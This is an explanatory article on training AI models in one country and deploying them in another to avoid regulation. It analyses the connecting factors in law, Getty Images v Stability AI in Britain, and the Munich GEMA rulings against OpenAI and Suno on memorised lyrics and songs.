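# Training AI models abroad and deploying them at home to avoid regulation

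## What can be moved abroad and what the law can attach to

Offshore training means running the computation that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model in one country and offering the finished model in another. Many legal rules cover only acts on a country's own territory, so a rule about training may not apply to a model trained abroad, even if people at home use it every day. The problem has come up in copyright, data protection, tax, AI safety legislation and export control, and the answers differ considerably between those fields.

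### From training run to deployment

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software gives the model a piece of data, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats, usually for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the typical exercise for text, in which the model receives the start of a sentence and predicts the next word. Developers call this first, very large stage pre-training. They then fine-tune the model for a task on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Finally, they deploy it, either by running it on servers and selling access or by publishing the weights for others to download.

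A trained model is a set of weights that can be stored in a file. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can transfer the file in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. Often the file doesn't need to be moved, because a user in London can send a question to a server in Virginia and get a reply in seconds.

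A developer would not ship a large data centre's hardware abroad to escape a law. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Nvidia chips and more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. A developer can instead rent capacity in an existing facility abroad.

Large developers can move training abroad more easily than small ones. The UK Government notes that British firms that fine-tune other companies' models on specialist data are less likely to be able to move that work abroad, and that small firms struggle with the cost and legal risk of training overseas. Some copying also stays local, because a company that connects a model to its own document store, so the model can look things up, copies those documents wherever it processes them.

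### Five facts a law can attach to

A country's law can govern a matter only if some fact ties the matter to that country. Lawyers call this fact a connecting factor. Five connecting factors matter most in disputes about AI training.

The oldest basis for applying a country's law is territoriality, the principle that the law governs what people do on the country's territory. Copyright follows this principle closely. Someone who downloads a novel to train a model makes a copy under British law if they do it in Britain, and under American law if they do it in Texas.

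The law can also attach to the market where a model is sold. The European Union's general AI statute, the AI Act, applies to a company that places a model on the Union market even if the company and its servers are in California. Such a rule is still territorial in one sense, because the sale happens at home, but the conditions for the sale can concern things that happened abroad.

A law can also attach to the place where the developer or user is based. The EU AI Act covers businesses established in the Union that use AI systems in their work, so it still applies to a bank in Frankfurt that runs its system on a Canadian server.

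The origin of the data is a fourth factor. In an Illinois case, Google argued that the state's law on biometric information, such as face measurements, could not apply to processing on remote servers. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), the court refused to dismiss the claim, pointing to photographs that Illinois residents had taken and uploaded from an Illinois internet address. The ruling let the case continue without deciding who was right.

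Finally, the law can attach to the origin of the hardware. American export rules on advanced AI chips continue to apply after the chips leave the United States, so they can cover a data centre in a third country even if no American company is involved in running it.

An invented developer, Heron, illustrates how much depends on what the law attaches to. Heron's head office and customers are in country A, along with many of the writers whose texts it uses for training. Country A requires a licence for every work Heron copies. Heron rents chips in country B, where such copying needs no licence, and trains its next model there. The chips were designed in country C.

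If A's licensing rule attaches to the act of copying, Heron has escaped it, provided it moves all the copying. Collecting and cleaning a dataset also produce copies, and a working set left on an office server in A remains subject to A's law. If the rule attaches to the market, Heron still needs licences to sell the model in A and can avoid them only by giving up its customers there. If the rule attaches to developers based in A, Heron would have to relocate the company itself, or put the training into a foreign subsidiary and hope that A's law treats the two as separate. If the rule attaches to the origin of the data, Heron would have to remove the texts by A's authors, assuming it can identify them. C's export rules apply to the chips wherever they go, regardless of A's and B's laws, so Heron could face a licensing problem in B that it did not have in A.

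Moving training abroad avoids only the rules tied to where training happens, so a legislature can still regulate the models sold in its market. Developers can respond by leaving that market. One option in a UK government consultation would apply British copyright law to any model available in Britain, wherever it was trained. In its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government warns that developers might delay or withdraw their models. It cites Meta, which cancelled the European release of a leading Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. It also says that the EU's transparency rules have not driven developers out.

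### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Heron's move to B is avoidance, because it arranged its affairs so that A's rule did not apply. If it had trained in A and told a court that it trained in B, that would be evasion, because Heron would have broken a rule that applied to it and hidden the fact. The distinction is most familiar from tax law, where investigators can ask for accounts. With AI training, the difference may depend on where some chips were running during a particular few months, which outsiders can seldom see. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it could not show that any of the training had happened in Britain.

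Yew and colleagues study conduct that falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, for which they borrow the word "avoision". They count conduct under the EU AI Act as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and is profitable. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while the Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm facing both has reason to obey the text of the Act while looking for ways to reduce what it must do.

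They sort the tactics into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes:

- **Scope.** The firm tries to stay outside the Act altogether, for instance by running a system abroad and having a person there pass on a decision based on its output.
- **Exemptions.** The firm accepts that the Act applies in general and claims a carve-out, for instance by presenting commercial work as research.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts regulation but aims for a lighter class, for instance by presenting a teaching system, which the Act treats as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

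Yew and colleagues put server placement in the first tier, but this part of their argument is weaker than the rest. They reason that businesses established in the Union may move their servers out because the Act covers them, but a business that does so is still established in the Union. Their copyright example is better. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the Union, so a firm that trains elsewhere can exploit the uncertainty.

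Whether offshore training meets the second test, that it runs against the law's intent, depends on the law's purpose. A developer that has always trained in Texas and later opens a London office has not circumvented anything. Copyright is territorial, and a legislature that leaves its limits in place may be content with the result. The charge of avoision is stronger where lawmakers have said they want to prevent circumvention, as EU lawmakers did in the preamble to the AI Act.

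Lawmakers can respond to avoidance by changing the rule, and firms can respond to the change. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat this as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade (a term that, for them, includes lawful avoidance). The government then tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, and companies may respond by leaving the market. Heron's case fits this closely. Heron evades the rule by training in B, and the government responds by basing the rule on the place of the market instead of the place of the act, which leaves Heron with the option of withdrawing.

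Between countries, the same authors describe four possible outcomes:

1. many national regimes that put up with some arbitrage, meaning the practice of choosing a location for its lighter rules;
2. harmonisation by agreement;
3. one strict jurisdiction whose rules companies adopt everywhere, as Apple did with the EU's standard phone charger;
4. full fragmentation, with separate products for separate countries.

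Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If every country closes the gaps in its rules in its own way, developers lose the savings from building one model for the whole world. The paper expects governments to insist on their own rules where they care most, for instance over training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. It interprets the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, as an invitation to move operations to the United States. The paper offers theory and illustrations, and does not measure how many firms have moved.

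### Why training runs happen where they do

Most of the evidence on location concerns data centres, where the main factor is electricity, especially how soon a site can get it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, worth about $10 billion over its life, and changed one condition at a time. For an American site, a one-year delay costs $543 million, doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers costs $172 million. Chips make up most of the capital cost but hardly affect the comparison between countries, because they sell at similar prices everywhere.

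Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. At American rates, the ten-month difference between Britain and the United States would cost between $350 million and $550 million. That alone could keep large training facilities out of Britain, whatever its copyright law provides. However, the model describes a commercial data centre smaller than those now used for the largest training runs, and it does not include copyright or AI legislation, so its results cannot rule out an effect from those laws.

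Surveys and advisers do report that law is a factor in choosing where to put computing. In the data-centre operator Flexential's survey, *2026 State of AI Infrastructure Report* (2026), 55% of respondents named power cost as a consideration in choosing a region and 47% named data residency, meaning where data has to be kept. Data residency usually keeps work in a country rather than sending it abroad. The survey also covers AI workloads of every kind, most of them very different from a frontier training run. In *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026), attorneys at the law firm Nixon Peabody judge that legislation, regulation and community action now shape American siting decisions as much as access to power.

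Britain is the best test of whether copyright law drives training abroad. Large developers told the UK government that they train their main models outside the country, usually in the United States, and the government knows of no frontier training in British data centres. Developers have cited copyright as a barrier. Officials think it probably is one, but say that computing capacity and energy costs may also explain the pattern. In a survey they cite, about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocation. Over 25% of firms gave funding or a larger market as the reason, and just over 10% gave the regulatory environment.

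The United States has quick access to power, plentiful chips and fair use, a copyright defence that developers rely on. Any of these could explain why training gathers there, so their effects are hard to separate. Copyright law alone seems unlikely to be the explanation, because a developer that cared only about copyright risk would probably pick Singapore. Singapore has an express exception that covers training machine-learning systems, commercial or not, whereas fair use in America is the subject of dozens of lawsuits.

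Companies' own statements are limited evidence of whether regulation drives training abroad. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project, and said it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Leading developers rarely name law as a reason for such decisions. But OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans ahead of a stock-market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties lay behind the pause. OpenAI also held back an investment rather than moving a training run.

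Predictions of offshoring are easier to find than instances. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compared AI with shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules, and imagined a Bermuda holding company running an Irish algorithm in a Brazilian data centre. Tshilidzi Marwala, in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), warns that developers "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions, but gives no example. Yew and colleagues concede that avoision under the AI Act has so far been little documented.

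The evidence is thin and includes no documented case of a developer moving a training run to another country to escape a rule at home. Such moves could have happened without outsiders learning of them, since a developer has no reason to announce one. Chinese developers who rent American chips abroad train there because American law limits their access to the hardware at home, not to escape a Chinese rule.

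## Britain: Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, the English company that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, says it trained the model on rented servers outside the United Kingdom. In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued it in London, alleging that it had copied millions of photographs without consent. Nearly three years later the court issued the first British ruling on copyright and AI training. Getty had by then dropped its claim about the training, so the court never decided whether training on unlicensed works infringes British copyright. It did decide whether a model trained abroad and brought into Britain counts as an unlawful copy.

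### The claims and the missing evidence

Stable Diffusion grew out of research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability gave two of the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon servers, and the first public versions came out in August 2022. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described the training in her High Court judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. Every version was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a German non-profit's list of 5.85 billion web addresses of captioned pictures. The list contained no pictures, so whoever trained the model had to download them to the servers and then load temporary copies into the chips' memory. Stability accepted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's websites.

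Getty brought several claims, and they attached to different events:

| Claim | What had to happen in Britain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copying during training and development | The copying itself | Getty abandoned it in June 2025 |
| Copying in the model's outputs | Generation of infringing pictures | Getty abandoned it after Stability blocked the prompts |
| Database right | Linked to the training and output claims | Getty abandoned it along with them |
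| Secondary infringement | Import of, or dealing in, an infringing copy | The High Court dismissed it; Getty appealed |
| Trade marks | Use of Getty's marks on pictures generated for British users | Getty succeeded in part |

Stability tried to have the training claim thrown out before trial, but the judge refused, and the claim went to a hearing in June 2025. It covered "development" as well as training. One expert, Professor Farid, explained that developers typically keep the dataset on a local desktop or laptop during the initial work. A copy on a laptop in London would be a copy made in Britain, wherever the main training run took place. Getty had no evidence that any of this work had happened in Britain, and it dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. In a letter of 20 June, it attributed the decision to the oral evidence.

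The court never found that Stability had trained the model abroad. Stability had always said it did, but it did not ask for a declaration, and the judge saw no need to decide the point. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the use of computers outside the country was the "single fact" that defeated the claim, even though Stability had developers in Britain. It would be more exact to say that Getty had to prove copying in Britain and couldn't. Sidley Austin's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* draws the same lesson for copyright holders. Such copying is hard for them to prove because the developer holds the records of where its staff and servers worked.

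In December 2025, the judge in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) formally dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. She wanted the order to record that Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions before dropping them, so that nobody in Britain or elsewhere could suggest that a court had ruled on them.

Getty had more success with its trade mark claim. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with a distorted Getty watermark, and the judge found that this infringed Getty's marks in limited respects. The place of training did not matter because the claim concerned what British users received. The ruling had little practical effect because Stability had already retired those versions.

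### Can weights be an infringing copy?

British law distinguishes primary infringement, such as copying a work without permission, from secondary infringement, such as dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Under section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes by importing an infringing copy into the United Kingdom other than for private and domestic use. Section 23 covers selling or distributing infringing copies, or possessing them in the course of a business. Under both sections, the copy must be an "article", and the person must know or have reason to believe that it is an infringing copy.

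Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. Section 27(3) also covers an article that someone has imported, or proposes to import, into the United Kingdom if making it there would have infringed. For example, if a British novel is out of copyright abroad but still protected in Britain, a foreign printer can lawfully print an unlicensed edition, but a wholesaler who knowingly imports the books into Britain infringes under section 22.

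Both sides agreed that training Stable Diffusion had involved storing copies of pictures. Getty argued that this would have been unlawful in Britain, so the model's weights were an infringing copy when they arrived there. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) called this a novel attempt to overcome territoriality. It said that if the argument had succeeded, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have become infringing once someone downloaded it in the UK.

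Stability objected that the training took place in the United States and that the model had never been in contact with a British copyright work. That objection is weak on its own because section 27(3) covers things made abroad, so foreign manufacture can't be a defence. Stability needed another reason why the weights fell outside the definition, and it offered two.

Stability argued that model weights are not an "article" because an article must be a physical object. It cited a case about imported shoes, where the judge treated importation as the moment the goods physically arrived, and cases where courts refused to treat information as something a person can possess. Getty pointed to newspaper articles and said people can also import, sell and distribute intangible things.

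The judge agreed with Getty. Under section 17, copying a work includes storing it in any medium by electronic means, so she reasoned that an infringing copy can be electronic. This includes a copy in cloud storage, which nobody had in mind in 1988. She relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which lets courts apply it to later technology if the new facts are of the same kind as those it originally covered. If only physical objects counted, authors would have no protection where the copy and the dealing were both electronic.

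Her description of the cloud as intangible is imprecise, because cloud files are stored on disks in a data centre. Her conclusion doesn't depend on that description, since no disk crosses the border in a download. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) raises a different doubt, that treating something intangible as an "article" appears to depart from EU copyright principles, and so from the EU law that Britain kept after leaving.

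Stability had put several versions of the weights on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. The judge held that downloading them from there to a computer in Britain is importation, and found that this had happened many times, perhaps millions. Under section 27(3), it doesn't matter who does the importing. She also found that Stability had distributed these versions through the platform and had reason to know the relevant facts. In an internal chat in June 2022, staff had discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and expected people to complain about the use of their copyrighted data. Getty had therefore won on every element of the claim except one.

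**What makes a copy "infringing".** Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained any of its photographs. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) points out that Getty relied on a reading of section 27(3) under which the model could be an infringing copy without containing one.

The technical evidence helps to explain the choice. Professor Brox, an expert witness, put the downloaded LAION-5B dataset at about 220 terabytes and the early Stable Diffusion weights at 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset was therefore about 64,000 times larger than the weights, which had room for roughly 0.6 bytes per picture, less than a computer needs to store one letter. The model could not have stored every picture, but the experts agreed that such models sometimes memorise individual images, mostly ones that appear many times in the training data. Getty had no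 evidence that this had happened to any of its own pictures.

So Getty relied on the wording of the definition, under which an article is infringing if its "making" would have infringed copyright. It cited *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about computer memory chips that held a pirated copy of a game's data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie had held that a chip became an infringing article because of the way it was made, and that keeping the copy was "no part of the definition". Getty said the same was true of a model, since its developer makes the weights and the unlawful copies in a single process.

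The judge rejected this for three connected reasons:

1. "Infringing copy" is a defined phrase, but the word "copy" inside it still carries the meaning that section 17 gives it, which is a reproduction of the work. She took this approach from a pensions case in which the court had used the ordinary meaning of a defined phrase to interpret its definition.
2. The memory chip in *Sony v Ball* had at least held a copy, and it was an infringing article only for as long as it did. The final weights of Stable Diffusion had never held one.
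3. The "making" of an intangible article is the production of the final record, here the file of weights. The process that led up to it doesn't count.

The third reason matters most. If "making" covers the whole process of producing the weights, then making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have involved infringement throughout, and Getty's reading follows the statute closely. If it covers only the production of the final file, nothing unlawful happens, because the file consists of numbers and neither contains nor reproduces a photograph.

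The judge's narrower reading fits how lawyers would probably treat other works made using unlawful copies. Suppose a historian photocopies hundreds of articles without permission and then writes a textbook in her own words. The photocopying may infringe copyright, but few lawyers would call the textbook an infringing copy of the articles. If unlawful copying during production were enough, it would be hard to explain why the textbook isn't one. Getty could reply that the photocopies only inform the historian, while training pictures directly change the weights that make up the model. The judge accepted that they do, but still thought this insufficient to make the model an infringing copy.

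The judge's answer on the purpose of the Act is less convincing. Getty's counsel, Lindsay Lane, argued that section 27 should stop people from carrying out infringing acts abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that Parliament cannot have meant to catch a model that is not an infringing copy. But Getty had raised the Act's purpose to help settle whether the model was an infringing copy, so her reply assumed the answer. When she granted permission to appeal a month later, she said that reasonable lawyers might differ on the point.

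The ruling does not favour foreign models over British ones once they are trained. The definition of an infringing copy uses the same words for articles made in Britain, so a model trained unlawfully in London would not be an infringing copy either, provided it contained no works. The London developer would be liable for its copying during training and the foreign developer would not, but the law would treat anyone who later distributed either model in Britain the same way.

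The judgment depends on Getty's acceptance that this particular model held none of its pictures, so Sidley Austin's conclusion that companies training outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it" is too broad. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the UK Government expects that the result could be different where a right holder shows that a model does contain a work. A court in Munich has found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics. A British claimant with similar evidence could use the judge's rulings on articles and imports, and the model's foreign origin would not help the defendant.

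### Downloaded weights and hosted access

Users could download Stable Diffusion's weights from Hugging Face and run them on their own computers, or they could use Stability's website DreamStudio, which ran the model on servers abroad and sent back the pictures. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio did not import the model, because no copy of it reached the user. The judge held that supplying remote software services in this way could never be secondary infringement, whatever the right reading of "infringing copy". She thought the same of the paid platform that let other companies' software send requests to Stability's models.

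This limits what Getty could gain from winning the point about infringing copies. A developer that trains abroad, keeps its weights on foreign servers and sells access to British customers would not be liable under sections 22 and 23 even if its model had memorised whole novels. Companies such as OpenAI and Google mainly sell this way. A ruling for Getty would mainly expose developers that publish their weights, and a developer worried about British liability could respond by keeping its model closed.

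Getty's reading could also affect British firms that have not trained a base model themselves. The UK Government notes that many developers in Britain fine-tune base models from the United States or China for particular tasks. A firm that downloads foreign weights for its business is an importer under section 22. At present, this creates no liability under that section unless the weights contain someone's work. If Getty's reading prevailed, the firm would risk liability for copying that another company did abroad, and the publicity around the case would make it hard for the firm to claim that it did not know. A developer that moved its weights to a London data centre, perhaps to give customers faster replies, would face a similar problem, because it would then possess them in Britain in the course of a business.

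Hosted services are still open to other claims. The UK Government considers that both the user and the provider may be liable if a service's output reproduces a substantial part of a protected work. Getty's outputs claim was of this kind, and it ended without a ruling after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Such a claim concerns what the user receives, so training the model abroad is no defence. However, the claimant must find infringing outputs, and the developer can block the prompts that produced them.

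### The appeal

In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on all its grounds. She said that no court had considered the question before and that the answer could have far-reaching effects on AI models and software generally. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings.

The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026. The appeal concerns only the secondary infringement claim, so it cannot settle whether training on unlicensed works in Britain is lawful (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty asked the court to adopt the reading of "infringing copy" that the High Court had rejected. Stability replied that any change in the law is a matter for Parliament. The BPI, the British record industry's trade body, warned about offshore training.

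Both sides can draw on a passage the judge quoted from Lord Wilberforce, who said in a 1981 case that courts may extend an old statute to new facts of the same kind but may not fill gaps by asking what Parliament would have done. Getty can argue that it asks for no extension, because section 27(3) already covers things made abroad by unlawful copying. Stability can argue that a product containing no copy is a different kind of thing from the books and records the section was meant for, so including it would fill a gap.

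The High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. If Getty wins the appeal, much of the rest of the case will already have been decided, because the judge made findings on importation, distribution and Stability's knowledge in case she was wrong about the law. Getty would still have to prove that it owns each work it relies on, which proved difficult even for a small sample. For two photographs of a cricket ground, it said the photographer had been employed since 1998 by a company that did not exist until 2006, and the judge held that Getty had not proved its title.

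### Requiring licences for models trained abroad

Parliament could settle the matter by amending the Act. The government consulted on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025 and received 11,520 responses. Its preferred option was an exception that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. 3% of respondents supported it. In March 2026 the government withdrew its preference and promised not to reform the law until it was confident of the effects.

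The exception would have done little to reduce offshore training. An owner's opt-out under British law does not bind a developer in Texas, and the Startup Coalition, which represents British start-ups, told the government that AI models would be trained on British data whether or not the owners opted out. Officials also did not expect the exception to bring many training runs to Britain. Developers already abroad may see little reason to move, and some have trained overseas even on datasets they had licensed in Britain.

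The option aimed at foreign models would require licences in all cases, including for models imported into the UK. In its impact assessment, the UK Government expects this to increase licensing and payments to creators. It also warns of delays and withdrawals, which would happen if licences cost too much relative to what developers earn in the British market. These would slow the adoption of AI across the economy and deprive users, including the creative industries, of useful tools.

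The government did not estimate how likely this is or what it would cost. It put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option and named no preferred one, on the ground that the evidence is changing too quickly. The figures it does give show only the size of what is at stake:

- The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, nearly 6% of the total.
- The AI sector contributed about £12 billion in 2024, and firms with headquarters abroad earned just over half of its revenue.
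- AI adoption could add between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030, on estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.
- A quarter of British firms used some form of AI in January 2026, up from 16% a year earlier.

The creative industries' total includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that contains many AI companies, so it can't simply be compared with the AI sector's total. The OECD range covers all the gains from adopting AI, and nobody has estimated what fraction of them a licensing rule would put at risk. That fraction would depend on whether developers withheld their models for months or permanently, and on how well British firms could manage with the remaining models.

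Britain also loses less from offshore training than the term suggests, because a company can keep its researchers in London while renting chips in Virginia. Officials distinguish training a model from developing it, which includes design work that needs no large dataset. British-based staff help develop frontier models that companies train elsewhere, and this part of the industry contributed around £2 billion in 2024.

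Getty lost its training claim because it could not show where the copying took place. If a licensing rule covered every model on the British market, Getty would only have to show what the developer had copied. That was feasible for Stable Diffusion, because the documentation for the early versions named the public dataset, which Getty could search for its own web addresses. The documentation for the later XL versions no longer described the training data. In a survey of artists that the government cited, 22% had identified their work as used in AI training and 63% were unsure. Without a duty to disclose training data, many copyright owners would not know whether they had a claim, which is why creative industry groups pressed for transparency rules alongside stronger copyright.

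If such a rule covered only "imported" models and courts kept the High Court's view of importation, it would not cover a service running on foreign servers, and developers could avoid the licence by not releasing their weights. To reach hosted models, Parliament would have to apply the duty to making a model available to users in Britain.

Some respondents asked the government to apply British copyright law to models trained overseas. For now the government proposes only to monitor foreign developments and court rulings, and it wants any new enforcement measure to preserve Britain's access to the latest technology. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee has held an inquiry into AI and copyright, and ministers have promised to consider its findings.

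## Training where copyright law permits it, then selling in Germany

The English court found that Stable Diffusion held no copies of Getty's pictures, a point Getty had not disputed. A week later, a court in Munich found copies of the claimant's song lyrics inside a model that could reproduce them. The Munich court's reasoning applies wherever the training took place.

Suppose Heron, the invented developer, sells a chatbot and a music generator in Germany, its home market, and wants to train both in a country whose copyright law permits the training.

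### What the permissive laws allow

Germany allows a good deal of training. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which section 44b of the German Copyright Act implements, lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns. This doesn't apply if the owners have reserved their rights, which they can do online with a machine-readable signal such as a robots.txt file that disallows crawlers. By training abroad, Heron would mainly avoid those reservations.

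**Japan.** Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any necessary use of a work when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example, and commercial developers may rely on the article. It contains no opt-out and no express requirement of lawful access. Its main limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, guidance that does not bind the courts. It applies this limit to copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. It also says that the article does not protect a developer who trains a model to reproduce the expression in the training works, and that a model that often generates close likenesses of those works may itself be a copy of them.

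**Singapore.** Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Contract terms cannot exclude this permission. The developer needs lawful access, so someone who bypasses a paywall is not protected. The developer may not use the copies for any other purpose, or supply them to others except to verify results or for joint research. If weights can contain copies of songs, a developer that sells the model may be supplying those copies in breach of this restriction.

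**The United States.** American copyright law has no exception specifically for training, so developers rely on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the judge in Meta's case warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic still faced a claim over pirated books in its library, which it settled for about $3,000 per book for roughly 482,000 books, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

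On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes (summaries of points of law) from its competitor Westlaw. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court in the current wave of AI training cases. The ruling is bad news for a developer whose product replaces what it copied. It does not settle whether training a general chatbot is fair use, because Ross's tool did not generate new content and the court announced the result with its reasoning under seal.

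| Law | Main conditions | Can owners opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Germany | Lawful access | Yes |
| Japan | No purpose of enjoying the works; no unreasonable prejudice to the owner | No general right |
| Singapore | Lawful access; copies serve only the analysis | No |
| United States | Four factors, case by case | No general right |

Scholars have long noticed that developers can choose among these laws. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of scholars would apply EU copyright law to any model that enters the Union market. The AI Act's copyright duty is a step toward this, but Quintais points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) that copyright law itself still depends on where a model is trained.

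### Song lyrics in a language model

These laws cover copying during training, but they don't permit Heron to do anything in Germany, where copyright separately applies to storing a work on a server and communicating it to the public.

GEMA, the German collecting society that manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed only a claim over the false attribution of altered lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

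GEMA's evidence came from ChatGPT, which answered simple questions with large parts of the lyrics, mostly word for word. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that these probabilities were often close to 100% in the memorised passages. A long exact quotation requires such high probabilities because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. At 99% per token, a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities reproduces a 100-token passage exactly about 37% of the time. At 90%, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts. A long exact quotation in reply to a short question is therefore strong evidence that the model has retained the text.

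The court then held that lyrics fixed in a model's numerical weights in a retrievable way are a reproduction under EU law, which gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that the judges counted this as one reproduction and the text in the chatbot's answer as another. They also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rejecting its argument that users were.

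OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that the exception covers copying to build a training dataset but refused to apply it to the training of these models. The court reasoned that lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as confirming that developers may train under the exception, provided the training does not lead to memorisation.

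According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the injunction covers reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Heron would face the same order if it put a model that had memorised the lyrics on a German server, even if the training had been lawful in Tokyo. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Songs in a music generator

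The same chamber also ruled on training abroad when it decided GEMA's case against Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno is an American company whose website generates songs from text prompts. It had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including six works that GEMA sued over, among them "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Daddy Cool". It got the recordings by stream-ripping (saving streams as files) and circumvented a YouTube protection that keeps changing each file's hidden address.

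GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They sometimes had to repeat the prompt many times to get a recognisable version. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for the other works. The judges themselves compared the songs and refused Suno's request for an expert. They disregarded minor differences in the melody if a listener would still recognise the original.

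The court found that Suno's model contained the songs even though its outputs vary from one attempt to the next. It reasoned that the model always calculates the same result from the same input and internal state, and that a separate selection step then adds the randomness. The court also compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which discard detail and still count as copies. Suno kept its model on German edge servers, which are machines placed near users to speed up replies, so the judges found a reproduction in Germany.

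The court rejected the exception for text and data mining on two independent grounds. It held that keeping a song in the weights is not analysis, and that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because it had circumvented YouTube's protection.

The chamber could rule on the copying done for training in the United States because GEMA is a collecting society. Section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer in one court, and the judges took this to include infringements abroad. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that other rights holders, such as publishers and record labels, cannot use this forum. A novelist who sued Heron individually would probably have to limit the claim to what Heron did in Germany.

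Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection governs a copyright claim, even if that country is outside the EU. The Munich judges therefore applied American law to the copying done in the United States. They researched that law themselves, using the statute, the case law and a Munich research institute's library.

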